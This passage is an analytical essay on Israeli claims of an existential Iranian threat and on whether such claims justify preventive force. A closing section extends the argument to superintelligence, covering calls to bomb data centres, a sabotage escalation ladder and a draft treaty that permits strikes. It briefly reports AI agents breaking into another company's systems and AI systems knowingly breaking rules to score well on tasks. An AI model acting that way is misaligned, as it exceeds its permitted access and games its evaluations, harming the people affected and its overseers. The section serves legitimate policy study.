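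Olmert had likened Ahmadinejad, the former president, to Hitler. If Eyal's account is right, Israel now meant to put Ahmadinejad in charge of a country that, by Adam's count, had enough material for about eleven bombs. Nobody who thought he was another Hitler would have planned that. The planners may have believed that he had changed or that they could control him. Either way, they were judging him by his interests and circumstances, as critics of the analogy had long wanted Israel to judge Iran.

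### A warning about failure

The research division of Military Intelligence warned decision-makers that the plan had a low chance of success and that failure could lead Iran to rush to build a bomb. Shimon Peres, then outside the government, had raised the same objection to the Osirak raid.

In an example with invented figures, Iran has a 30% chance of building a bomb if Israel does nothing, 5% if the regime falls, and 35% if an attempt to topple it fails. The attempt then reduces the risk of a bomb only if its chance of success is above one in six. At one in ten, the overall risk rises to 32%. The size of the possible loss does not affect this result, so no one could rebut the analysts by appealing to the Holocaust. When Netanyahu argued that failure would still be better than inaction, he assumed that failure would leave Israel no worse off.

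Ministers and Mossad officials now say that the army went along with the plan in the first phase of the war. The army insists that it presented all the risks and reservations, some of them in writing. Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper that retold Bergman's report, adds that an intelligence researcher named Ofir wrote a dissenting letter that circulated widely and reached Netanyahu. A senior reserve officer said that such dissent satisfied the formal procedure but otherwise carried little weight. An answer to the letter would be stronger evidence of open debate than the fact that it reached Netanyahu, but nobody has published one yet.

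Trump vetoed the Kurdish invasion, and Netanyahu then pushed an improvised substitute. One minister told Eyal that Israel "paid a heavy price" for it, because the air force did not do everything it could have done against the nuclear programme. If that is true, pursuing the wider aim diverted aircraft from the nuclear programme, the danger that was supposed to justify the war.

The killing of Khamenei may also have removed a restraint, leaving Iran more willing to build a bomb even if the attacks made it less able to. American intelligence agencies had long held that he had not authorised a weapon. Adam calls Khamenei cruel and extreme but also a gifted politician, and says his son was more extreme even before Israel killed the son's parents, wife and daughter. Eichner (2026), in *Netanyahu ignores war's toll, but what did intelligence say*, reports that the agencies concluded in their 2026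 assessment that the attacks had devastated Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but were watching for signs that its leaders might now authorise a weapon.

### Natanz beside Auschwitz

A fragile ceasefire was in place when Holocaust Remembrance Day began on the evening of 13 April, and Israel broadcast a recorded ceremony instead of a live one. Netanyahu had said on the same occasion a year earlier that Israel would act on time. He now said that it had done so and had kept its promise to prevent a second Holocaust. Without the Israeli and American attacks, he said, "the names Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and Parchin might have been remembered eternally in infamy", like Auschwitz, Treblinka, Majdanek and Sobibor (Washington Jewish Week).

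Netanyahu paired Iranian enrichment plants, a uranium processing centre and a military complex with four camps in Poland where the Germans murdered people. Had Iran dropped a nuclear bomb on Israel, the world would have remembered the city it destroyed, as it remembers Hiroshima far better than the American plants that made the uranium. The comparison skipped everything that would have had to happen between enrichment and mass murder, including an order to build a weapon and another to use it, so a listener who accepts it has stopped asking how likely those steps were.

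The comparison also equates the bombing of Natanz with the raid on Auschwitz that the Allies refused to carry out. Netanyahu said future generations would not have to look back and "ask what if". But the Allies knew in 1944 that the killing was under way, whereas the attackers of Iran were acting on a prediction about what it would do.

Netanyahu then contrasted the helpless Jews of the 1940s with an Israel at the peak of its power. He said that whoever seeks to destroy Israel now "brings upon themselves destruction on a scale they never could imagine". Like his remark about "lunatics" in 2007, this threat makes sense only if Iran's leaders can be deterred.

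Netanyahu listed missiles, armed proxies and a fanatical ideology among the dangers, but by Washington Jewish Week's account he did not mention replacing the regime. Ministers had gone to war to create the conditions for a change of government, yet on one of the most solemn evenings of the year the public heard that the war had been about nuclear sites. The two aims are connected, since the leaders wanted a new regime partly to end the nuclear danger. But Netanyahu could claim to have prevented another Holocaust while the regime was still in place.

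### Saved from annihilation

On 15 June Netanyahu took questions from reporters for the first time since March. The United States and Iran seemed close to an agreement to end the war, and Israelis were criticising both its terms and what the fighting had achieved. "We removed from ourselves the danger of immediate annihilation," he said, according to Ynet. He claimed that Iran had been racing towards a weapon just before the war of June 2025, and that Israel had pushed away "for years" the danger that its population would be eliminated.

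He also said that Iran would already have atomic bombs without the two campaigns, as Bergman's commentary of that week records. When the first campaign began, he had said that Iran could have a bomb within a year, or even a few months. A year later he treated that possibility as a certainty. Nobody can check what would have happened without the attacks, because they changed Iran's programme.

Bergman accused Netanyahu of inflating a danger, ignoring his own responsibility for it and then claiming to have saved the country. A senior official told Bergman that colleagues were shocked when Netanyahu said after the first war that he had removed the nuclear and missile threats. The official called that claim "nothing compared to the lies" of June 2026. Bergman also complained that Netanyahu said too little about the present danger, since a threat he himself had warned about 14 years earlier had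 survived two rounds of fighting.

Netanyahu repeated the claim on 17 September at a campaign event for his party, Likud. He said that "Iran was about to make atomic bombs to destroy us" and that without his decisions "there might not be a State of Israel". In describing the country's security, he left out the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the toll of the wars.

Eichner compared the speech with intelligence agencies' public statements. The danger was serious, because the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day the 2025 war began. But no public evidence showed that Iran had assembled a bomb, and American intelligence agencies had said in 2025 that Iran was not building one.

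Netanyahu could have argued, consistently with this evidence, that even a small chance of destruction justified a war. That argument does not justify telling voters afterwards that the chance was high.

### Removed, and still there

Netanyahu's stated estimate of the threat changed after each campaign in 2025 and 2026. He said in June 2025 that the threats were gone, in April 2026 that Israel had kept its promise, and in June 2026 that the danger was years away. Early on 28 October, as the exit polls came in, he said that Iran was "weaker than ever" but that the struggle would not be over "as long as this fanatical regime exists", because it would always try to destroy Israel (Levinsohn 2026, *Netanyahu vows to confront Iran threat alongside Trump*).

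These statements can be consistent. Bombs destroy machines and buildings more easily than knowledge, and Iran still had scientists, uranium and a leader with new reasons for revenge. If Iran has a 20% chance each year of building a bomb, and a strike cuts this to zero for two years before it returns to 20%, the strike lowers the chance of an Iranian bomb over five years from 67% to 49%. A prime minister could then truthfully say both that he had removed the danger for now and that it had not gone away. In June Netanyahu said "for years", which implies that he expected the danger to return.

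His critics can reply that he treats every outcome as proof that he was right. If Iran does not get a bomb, he says he saved the country, and if it starts to rebuild, he says Israel has to finish the job. The wording of 28 October makes his claim harder to test, because it ties the threat to who governs Iran and no longer to anything an inspector could count. The fall of the regime would end the threat on this account, but would not show whether the threat had been as great as he said. Olmert, by contrast, stopped calling Syria an existential threat once its reactor was gone.

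The words "for years" are the testable part of Netanyahu's June claim. On 23 November, five months later, he accused opponents of playing down "the immediate threats" from Iran. Either the June estimate was wrong, Iran had recovered far faster than he expected, or the danger in November was not immediate, and he did not say which. The long-term claim that a hostile Iran will try to rebuild remains reasonable, but he did not explain in public why it made the threat urgent.

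The consistent reading has a further problem. If each attack only delays Iran's programme, its value depends on how long the delay lasts, and by Adam's account Israel had repeatedly overestimated how long Iran would need to recover. An official who overestimates the delay also overestimates how much risk a strike removes, and so will approve strikes that are not worth making.

### The generals and the election

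Netanyahu had tried to resume the war before the election of 27 October. According to Bergman, the Americans had asked Israel to prepare for a possible joint attack, and for six weeks Netanyahu tried to turn this request into an actual attack. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, and Omer Tishler, the air force commander, blocked an attack at that time. Zamir saw no immediate military need. Air force officers were worried about going into battle to rescue the prime minister's career, and Tishler told Netanyahu about their concern.

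The New York Times reported the dispute on election day. According to the summary of its report in Ynetnews' *Netanyahu sought Iran strike ahead of elections, IDF chief resisted, report says* (2026), Zamir resisted because he feared a wider conflict. Ynet's Hebrew summary adds that he opposed even a covert strike, because Iran might misread it. A week earlier, a former intelligence official had similarly warned in public that attacks on Iran's energy industry could start a regional war, strain Israel's missile defences and cripple its economy (Ben Ari, *'Sheer madness'*, 2026).

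Unlike Gabi Ashkenazi in 2010, Zamir did not oppose another war in principle. Bergman writes that Zamir felt a constitutional duty to let Israelis vote without outside disruption, and apparently considered it fulfilled when the polls closed. Three security officials told The New York Times that the army's position from then on was that Israel should join if the United States attacked but should not attack alone in the near term. They said there was no urgency.

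No bloc won a majority in the election. Likud was the largest party with 27 seats, but Netanyahu's bloc won only 53 of the 120. Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff whose party, Yashar, won 21 seats, led an alliance with 48. Mainly Arab parties held the remaining 19 (Rosenberg, 2026, *Build your own coalition*). On 8 November, Eisenkot received the mandate to form a government and had until 6 December to do so. Netanyahu stayed on as caretaker prime minister.

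A caretaker prime minister can still start a war. Guy Lurie of the Israel Democracy Institute says a caretaker government has the same formal powers as any other but also "a duty of restraint" (The Korea Times' *Netanyahu set to remain caretaker after inconclusive Israeli election*). The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu can still take Israel to war* notes that Israeli law raises questions about whether a caretaker may launch a new campaign. The day after the election, Eisenkot urged the heads of the security services to stand firm against a prime minister who had no mandate, without relying on the law.

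### The case for another attack

Netanyahu personally lobbied Trump and sent emissaries to the White House, the CIA and the American military command for the Middle East. He asked for a campaign of four to seven days, according to a New York Times report relayed in La Notizia's *Netanyahu preme su Trump per riprendere la guerra contro l'Iran*. A senior Israeli official denied that Netanyahu had pressured Trump. Netanyahu had not told Israelis why an attack was necessary now, what it would achieve or how to keep it from spreading, the New York Times noted in a later report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Netanyahu accused of pushing for new strikes on Iran* (2026).

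The reasons his officials gave in Washington were that Iran had rebuilt its stocks of missiles and drones, and had chemical and biological weapons that it could mount on drones or use against senior Americans. The defence minister, Israel Katz, told Israelis on 24 November that Iran was working on chemical weapons. American intelligence agencies had also seen Iran step up this work, but their prevailing view was that Iran wanted such weapons to deter an attack. An American official dismissed the chemical argument as completely baseless. Four Israeli and American officials doubted that ballistic missiles could deliver chemical weapons effectively, or that bombing could long prevent Iran from making them.

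In February the case for military action was based on uranium, missiles and the regime, and by November it also included poison gas. A country that wants to destroy another will look for new weapons when it loses the old ones, so a new weapon can be evidence that the threat continues. But a chemical attack could not do as much damage to Israel as several nuclear bombs. The estimated loss should therefore be lower for a chemical threat than for a nuclear one, and so should the risks Israel takes to prevent it.

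The deadline had little to do with Iran's programme either. The Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, and Israeli officials feared that Trump would then struggle to get money for a war. One senior American official said that the emergency was in Washington, not Tehran. A joint attack would probably do more damage than an attack by Israel alone, and the chance to make one might disappear, so the argument for hurrying has some merit. But it holds only if the attack is worth making, and the attack's supporters disagreed about its purpose.

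Bergman reports that some senior officers, whom Adam considers sincere, wanted to bomb Iran's oil, electricity and other civilian infrastructure. They reasoned that the earlier campaigns had fallen short only because Israel had not used enough force. Adam described this as a belief that there was always one more trick Israel had not tried.

Past failures should make people doubt that argument. Suppose an officer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that enough force can end the programme, and that if it can, each campaign has a 50% chance of success. After one failed campaign, he should lower the first estimate to 33%, and after two, to 20%. He may still favour a third campaign because it would be heavier, but he should be less confident that force can work than he was before the first.

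Adam, who had supported the 2025 war, called the new plan madness. He argued that Israel would bear some of the blame for a humanitarian crisis in Iran, a country of 90 million people, and that Iran would retaliate more effectively than before. It could, for example, destroy Saudi Arabia's desalination plants and leave the Gulf short of fresh water. Two American intelligence agencies thought that Iran might be rearming quickly to deter attacks on its civilians and infrastructure. If so, each side was treating the other's defensive preparations as proof of aggression, much as Dirk Moses predicts of groups that fear annihilation.

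According to Bergman, nobody dared ask Netanyahu about the moral consequences of a plan to deprive a population of water and power. The plan seems an obvious occasion to raise one of the four lessons that Israelis draw from the Holocaust, which is never to become perpetrators. Adam thinks such a plan would once have faced a hard review by Military Intelligence, the operations branch and the air force, but that many officers are now afraid to ask questions because of Netanyahu's criticism and political pressure. This is evidence that debate inside the army has narrowed. But the officers seem to fear for their careers, and none is reported to have fallen silent because someone mentioned the Holocaust.

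### Eisenkot, Netanyahu and Zimmt

Outside the army, politicians argued heatedly over another campaign. On 20 November Eisenkot accused Netanyahu of mixing political interests with operational timetables, which he called "madness and a source of danger". Three days later he said he saw "no direct and immediate threat" that required action in the coming weeks or before a new government took office. Netanyahu answered that "the Iranian threats are real" and that anyone who minimised them was doing so "for political reasons" (Forsher 2026, *Netanyahu accuses rivals of downplaying Iran threat to advance political agenda*).

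Eisenkot had made a limited claim about timing, but Netanyahu responded as if he had said Iran was harmless. Netanyahu also questioned Eisenkot's motives, a common response to people seen as appeasers. The charge was less damaging to Eisenkot than it would have been to someone else, because he had commanded the army, had served in Netanyahu's own war cabinet after October 2023, and wanted to stop Iran from getting a bomb.

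Raz Zimmt, who heads research on Iran at the Institute for National Security Studies, took a position between them. He saw a growing consensus among security officials that Israel would have to attack before long, as Iran's offensive forces grew, but no agreement on when. "Whether it really requires an immediate action? I doubt it," he told The New York Times, adding that it was very difficult to separate political considerations from the urgency of the threats.

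Netanyahu's spokesman, Doron Spielman, said that only the security of Israel and its citizens guided the prime minister. Spielman argued that Iran openly threatens Israel and the West and is seeking the means to carry out its threats, and that this danger does not depend on the political calendar (Adevărul's *Netanyahu vrea să atace Iranul*). This defence is somewhat credible because Netanyahu has said much the same about Iran since 1996, in government and in opposition, and has called stopping its bomb his life's mission. Even if he sincerely considers a war necessary, he could still benefit from it politically.

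Netanyahu's long record explains why he wants to stop Iran, but not why he wanted an attack in those particular weeks. Fighting could disrupt Eisenkot's coalition talks and create pressure for a unity government that included him. He had ruled out such a government during the election campaign, but on 7 November he began promoting one to "remove the Iranian nuclear threat", among other purposes. Two days later he said that his party, as the largest, should naturally lead it. Yair Golan, leader of the left-wing Democrats, accused him of pushing Israel into war for his political survival.

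Suspicion of this kind, fair or not, weakens a claim of existential threat. The New York Times observed that many Israelis struggled to trust Netanyahu on the need for an attack because they believed he would do almost anything to stay in power. A speaker who stands to gain from alarm needs better evidence, and Netanyahu offered the public very little. He gave private security briefings to two of Eisenkot's allies, Naftali Bennett and Avigdor Liberman. Zman Yisrael, an Israeli news site, reported that he had excluded senior officers from his political briefings, which kept the people least convinced of the urgency away from the politicians he needed to persuade.

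### Accepting the threat, refusing the strike

On 26 November an army spokesman said Israel was ready to strike at any moment, "including on our own, without the Americans" (Rosenberg 2026, *IDF declares Israel prepared to attack Iran without US*). He was describing the army's capability, and its commanders still advised against using it. Netanyahu called a meeting of the security cabinet, which had not met since 5 October. The cabinet had nevertheless reportedly told the army to raise its readiness for a strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Benjamin Netanyahu to convene Israel's Security Cabinet*).

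On 29 November, at a meeting mostly about Gaza, ministers discussed Iran's efforts to rebuild its nuclear and missile programmes. According to Ynet, the briefings indicated that neither the Americans nor the Israeli security services, apart from the new Mossad director, Roman Gofman, saw any development that required an immediate attack. Netanyahu sounded pessimistic about Trump, telling ministers that each day Trump did not decide to strike was in effect a decision not to.

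Gofman considered the threat serious and imminent, perhaps even immediate. But he too opposed attacking without the United States because he thought the strategic damage would outweigh the gains, according to a Channel 12 report cited in Levaton's *Mossad chief said to join Zamir in opposing unilateral strike on Iran*. He is the clearest example in 2026 of someone who fully shared the alarm but opposed the proposed strike, as Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz apparently did in 2011. Liberman, by then chairman of parliament's defence committee, likewise said in response to the reports of chemical weapons that neither the intelligence nor the operational considerations justified an independent strike.

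CNN reported that Netanyahu asked Eisenkot, in a two-hour meeting at military headquarters, to support an Israeli attack within days. He also reportedly asked Eisenkot to delay becoming prime minister for several months so that Netanyahu could "finish the job" against Iran. Eisenkot refused to back an attack without the Americans. Netanyahu's office called the details "a complete lie" (Weiss (2026), in *Netanyahu reportedly sought Eisenkot’s backing for Iran strike*). If CNN's two sources are right, Netanyahu tied the attack to his stay in office, as his critics had accused him of doing.

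He had also made a concession on 28 November, writing that "given the magnitude of the existential danger" he would let Eisenkot serve first in a rotating premiership (Jewish News' *Eisenkot pushes to meet 6 December deadline to form government*). The offer is consistent with sincere concern for national survival, but also with the self-interest of a politician who was about to lose office altogether and could regain it under the agreement. In either case he was using the existential claim to argue for a coalition, five months after announcing that the danger was years away.

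Trump ended the immediate prospect of an attack. On 30 November he said that Israel should not strike Iran before it had a new government, and an American official warned that a unilateral attack would end Netanyahu's relationship with him. Trump did not oppose the aim, and had urged Israelis to re-elect Netanyahu so that the two of them could finish the job. The next day he said that Iran was "not doing well", that he was not looking for a diplomatic agreement, and that the American blockade would last as long as necessary. He evidently thought that pressure was working and that waiting favoured him, not that the window for action was closing.

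Katz made a last argument on 2 December, accusing the opposition of rushing to form a government with Arab support to prevent a joint attack that was "necessary and vital". He called this an unprecedented abandonment of Israel's security (World Israel News' *Katz* (2026)). Eisenkot had objected only to an attack by the caretaker government outside a wider American operation. Trump, who had spoken to Eisenkot two days earlier, said that Eisenkot had "a very similar attitude on Iran" to Netanyahu's.

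The accusation did not deter Eisenkot's allies. On the evening of 2 December, Bennett refused to support a government that depended on the larger Arab alliance, but the next morning the other six members of his faction defied him and backed Eisenkot (The Straits Times' *Gadi Eisenkot on cusp of new Israel government after torpedo attempt backfires*). By that night, Eisenkot was close to forming a government but still lacked a majority, and Israel had not attacked.

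## Existential claims about AI and the case for force

Some researchers and officials say that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten the survival of humanity or of their own country. A few have concluded that governments should be ready to sabotage or bomb the data centres where companies develop it. A draft treaty on AI from November 2025 cites Israel's strikes on Iran that June as a precedent.

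The warnings mostly concern superintelligence, AI that does not yet exist and would far surpass people at nearly every mental task. Developers build today's most advanced AI in training runs, which use thousands of specialised chips to process huge amounts of data. A run produces a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who obtains them has a copy of the system.

### Two different threats

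One claim is that people will lose control of a superintelligence and it will kill everyone, perhaps as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

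The other claim is that a rival country will keep control of its superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the worst version of this "trampling", in which a state uses its advantage in AI to threaten another country's survival. They distinguish this threat to a particular country from a threat to humanity as a whole.

The fear of being trampled by a rival's AI resembles the Israeli case. It involves an enemy, a weapon and a guess about what the enemy will do with it, and the feared shift in power is large, fast and permanent, which is when Jack Levy expects the preventive motive to be strongest. The fear of losing control is different because a country's own programme is also a danger, whereas Israeli prime ministers did not have to fear that the bombs made at Dimona would act on their own. An American superintelligence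 that escaped control would kill Americans as well as Chinese people, so bombing a Chinese data centre would remove only part of the risk.

In 1945, American physicists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. The physicists' fear of igniting the atmosphere led them to demand better evidence about their own project.

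Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They combine the two claims, arguing that a rival's project threatens other states' survival whether the rival loses control of its AI or keeps control of a powerful one. On this view, a rival's safety work may do little to reassure a government that is already sure the rival is hostile. Suppose a rival building superintelligence has a 20% chance of losing control of it and, if it keeps control, a 90% chance of using it to subjugate others. The chance that one of these happens is 92%. If the rival cuts the chance of losing control to 5%, the total falls only to 90.5%. If the chance of subjugation were 10%, the same improvement would cut the total from 28% to 14.5%.

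### From an airstrike to a treaty

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known call for force in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for Time. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for armies. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

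Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* shows how some of the press understood Yudkowsky. He replied that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons against anyone. He meant that governments should be ready to destroy such a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons, and should say so beforehand so that the owner would not wrongly rely on a nuclear threat to protect it. The distinction is real, but the attack he defended could still start a nuclear war, and his essay ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

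Readers soon brought up the Osirak raid. In the comments on a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person argued that the raid was not a legal precedent for bombing countries that had not signed a treaty, because the raid was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it. The same person thought Israel had been right to carry it out.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under it, a state that tries to reach superintelligence alone should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. In their ladder of escalation, rivals first spy on the project, then sabotage it secretly, for instance by tampering with its training data or making its chips fail more often. Rivals then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or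 power supply, followed by physical attacks on the building. The final step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues say the great powers are already in this situation, and that physical attacks are "likely unnecessary". As a safeguard, they propose that governments make each step of escalation clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They do not call for bombing data centres, but they do want states to get better at sabotaging each other's projects with cyberattacks.

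Their scheme works only while data centres remain vulnerable. They estimate that burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a standard one, and they want governments to agree not to try. Iran's fortified plant at Fordow shows why a threatened government might dig anyway. Fordow was the main reason Ehud Barak warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity". A threat of sabotage meant to keep the peace could therefore lead a rival to build underground and create the same pressure to strike early.

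Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval for those above 10²², and restrict research that could make AI more capable. An article on "Protective Actions" would let any member act on credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, was building superintelligence or about to start. The permitted actions range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes.

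The draft makes such actions a last resort, normally after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a regime. The coalition's Executive Council would review every action afterwards, and the other members would agree not to retaliate against actions that met the rules.

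Three months after the draft appeared, Israel went to war with Iran again to create the conditions for regime change. The rule against regime change would have given other governments a clear standard for judging that war, though it might not have prevented it.

Two of the safeguards are weaker than they look. A member may skip the peaceful steps in an emergency or when time is short, so a government could avoid them by declaring a point of no return. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, so either could judge its own attack.

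Scher and colleagues say that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions", but in the terms used here they are describing preventive force. The draft's condition is that someone is building a superintelligence or is about to, not that the superintelligence is attacking or about to attack. They could answer that there might be too little time to act between the two. That is possible, but it is a prediction about a system that nobody has built.

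### The same claims as arguments for restraint

Most of the draft treaty concerns limits that its members would accept for themselves. A government that fears extinction has as much reason to stop its own companies as a rival's, so the fear leads naturally to such limits. Yudkowsky told governments to present nothing as a conflict between national interests. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

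Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Axios and Reuters reported that the United States and China agreed later that month to hold a dialogue on AI. It is unclear whether fear of extinction produced the dialogue, since rivals also talk to manage more ordinary dangers.

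Amodei's emphasis was different in 2023, when he told Congress that AI could pose extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two or three years. He also said that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. That is compatible with supporting a joint slowdown, since he was objecting to the United States stopping alone. But the policy depends heavily on which threat a speaker stresses, because someone who mainly fears losing control of AI wants everybody to slow down, while someone who mainly fears a rival wants to stay ahead.

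Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take both fears seriously but still oppose a race, because a country that races may lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of its own AI. They want the United States to improve AI safety alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China, which in their view does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

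### National survival and the debate over regulation

A claim of existential threat can also affect policy without leading to an attack. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that American politicians and companies use the rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate AI. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. In his view, talk of national security turns policy choices that have several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival", in which lenient regulation is the only patriotic option.

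Abiri cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. He also cites OpenAI, which warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state laws could undermine national security. He finds a similar pattern in China, where leaders describe AI as a contest between great powers. In July 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services, which produce text or images.

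Abiri then considers whether deregulation would deliver the promised security. It would do so only if a country's lead lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer. He doubts all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained by abandoning safety rules might disappear within a year. He also argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty.

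This is a good answer to people who invoke survival and offer no further argument. It is weaker evidence that such talk closes debate, because Abiri relies mostly on speeches and company submissions, which show what people said but not whom they persuaded. The appeal to national survival probably made regulation harder to defend, but some of his own facts show that it did not end the debate. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI warned of losing the race to China, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but it never became law. Democrats who accepted that America had to stay ahead still argued that well-designed rules would help it do so. China kept its security assessments and strict content controls.

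Much of the language Abiri quotes is also about leadership and dominance, which a country can lose and still survive. The companies had a commercial reason to oppose state laws whatever China did, and they may have used the rivalry to win support for a position they already held. Securitization theory usually concerns leaders who ask to break the rules in an emergency. Here the request was to avoid making rules at all, which is easier to grant because nobody has to approve anything as drastic as an attack.

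### A strike that risks nuclear war

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel attacked them, but the United States and China, which lead in AI, both have them. An attack on either could have far worse consequences than any an Israeli cabinet had to consider.

Let w be the chance that a strike starts a nuclear war, and N the loss if it does. If the other costs are small by comparison, C is about wN, and the strike threshold becomes wN/(rL). Suppose the strike removes a fifth of the risk from AI, so r is 0.2. The table gives the lowest probability of an AI catastrophe at which the strike would be worthwhile.

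| Chance that the strike starts a nuclear war (w) | AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 10 times as bad | 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 1% |

Domination by a rival belongs in the first column at most, because a nuclear war would probably also destroy the country's independence and kill far more of its people. If the strike has a 5% chance of starting such a war, a government would therefore need to think domination at least 25% likely before attacking. Extinction belongs in a column further to the right, because some people would survive a nuclear war and could have descendants. Someone who accepts the 10% estimate and considers extinction ten times as bad as nuclear war should be willing to run the 5% risk.

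A threat to humanity can justify a much more dangerous attack than a threat to a single nation can, although it gives less reason to treat anyone as an enemy. Yudkowsky's position that preventing extinction takes priority over preventing nuclear war follows from this reasoning, and it is not absurd if one accepts his view of the danger.

The weak point is r, which is hard to estimate and may not be positive. If a rival's project accounts for 40% of the world's risk, and a strike removes half of that without changing the risk from other projects, r is 0.2. If the rival rebuilds in secret with fewer safety checks, or the attacker's own companies speed up, r could be zero or negative. Even the threat of extinction could not then justify the strike. A government that bombs a rival's data centre to save humanity while continuing its own programme needs particularly good evidence that the total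 danger will fall.

### Fear without a memory

Israeli leaders spoke to people who had survived an attempt to exterminate them, or whose parents had, but nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are therefore likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction. They expect this to make preventive war less likely, but also to leave governments unprepared if the danger is real.

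People who warn about AI therefore draw on other histories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs, and take much of their strategy from the nuclear age. These comparisons help explain a possible imbalance of power, but few voters have family memories of the conquest. For this reason, existential claims about AI are probably less widely accepted than those about Iran, at least among the general public.

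A serious accident could change that. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the attack as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to score well on their tasks. If a later incident killed many people, politicians could invoke it for decades. They would then have to decide how closely a new danger resembled the old one, as Israeli leaders did with the Holocaust.

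### Counting chips instead of centrifuges

Although the evidence about Iran was disputed, inspectors could estimate how much uranium it had enriched, and physicists knew roughly how much a bomb needed. Nobody knows how much computing power would produce a superintelligence, or whether present methods could produce one. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same system and reach very different conclusions about the balance of power.

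A survey in which experts give a 10% chance of extinction shows that informed people are worried, which matters, but it does not identify a project that is about to cause the catastrophe, as an inspector's report might. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Her conclusion supports caution, but a government would need much stronger evidence to justify bombing a particular building.

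The draft treaty's limits on computing power would give inspectors something to measure. AI training suits inspection in some respects because it needs thousands of expensive chips that few companies can make. But better methods keep reducing the number of operations needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a banned system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, few enough that it would not need approval. The draft restricts research partly for this reason, and lets the coalition change the limits.

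### What would be left after a strike

Israeli pilots could destroy Osirak because the danger was in one place, whereas the weights of an AI system can be stored in several. An attack on a data centre destroys chips, which are costly and slow to replace, but it does not destroy copies of the weights held elsewhere or the developers' knowledge. Iran's scientists also kept their knowledge after the bombing of 2025, but they could not copy centrifuges as easily as a developer can copy weights.

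Other developers would also carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. By the same reasoning, destroying the leading American project might delay superintelligence by only about six months, unless the attack also frightened others into stopping. An attacker who wanted a much longer delay would have to hit several companies in more than one country, or the factories in Taiwan that make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and either attack would be close to a general war.

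A strike could even speed up the race. After the Osirak raid, Saddam Hussein authorised a secret weapons programme more determined than the one Israel had bombed. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that this may change as governments see what is at stake. An attack would give governments a strong reason to build them. Military developers under orders to catch up might replace commercial ones, which outsiders can at least partly observe. If China is not yet set on reaching superintelligence first, bombing its data centres would probably persuade it to try.

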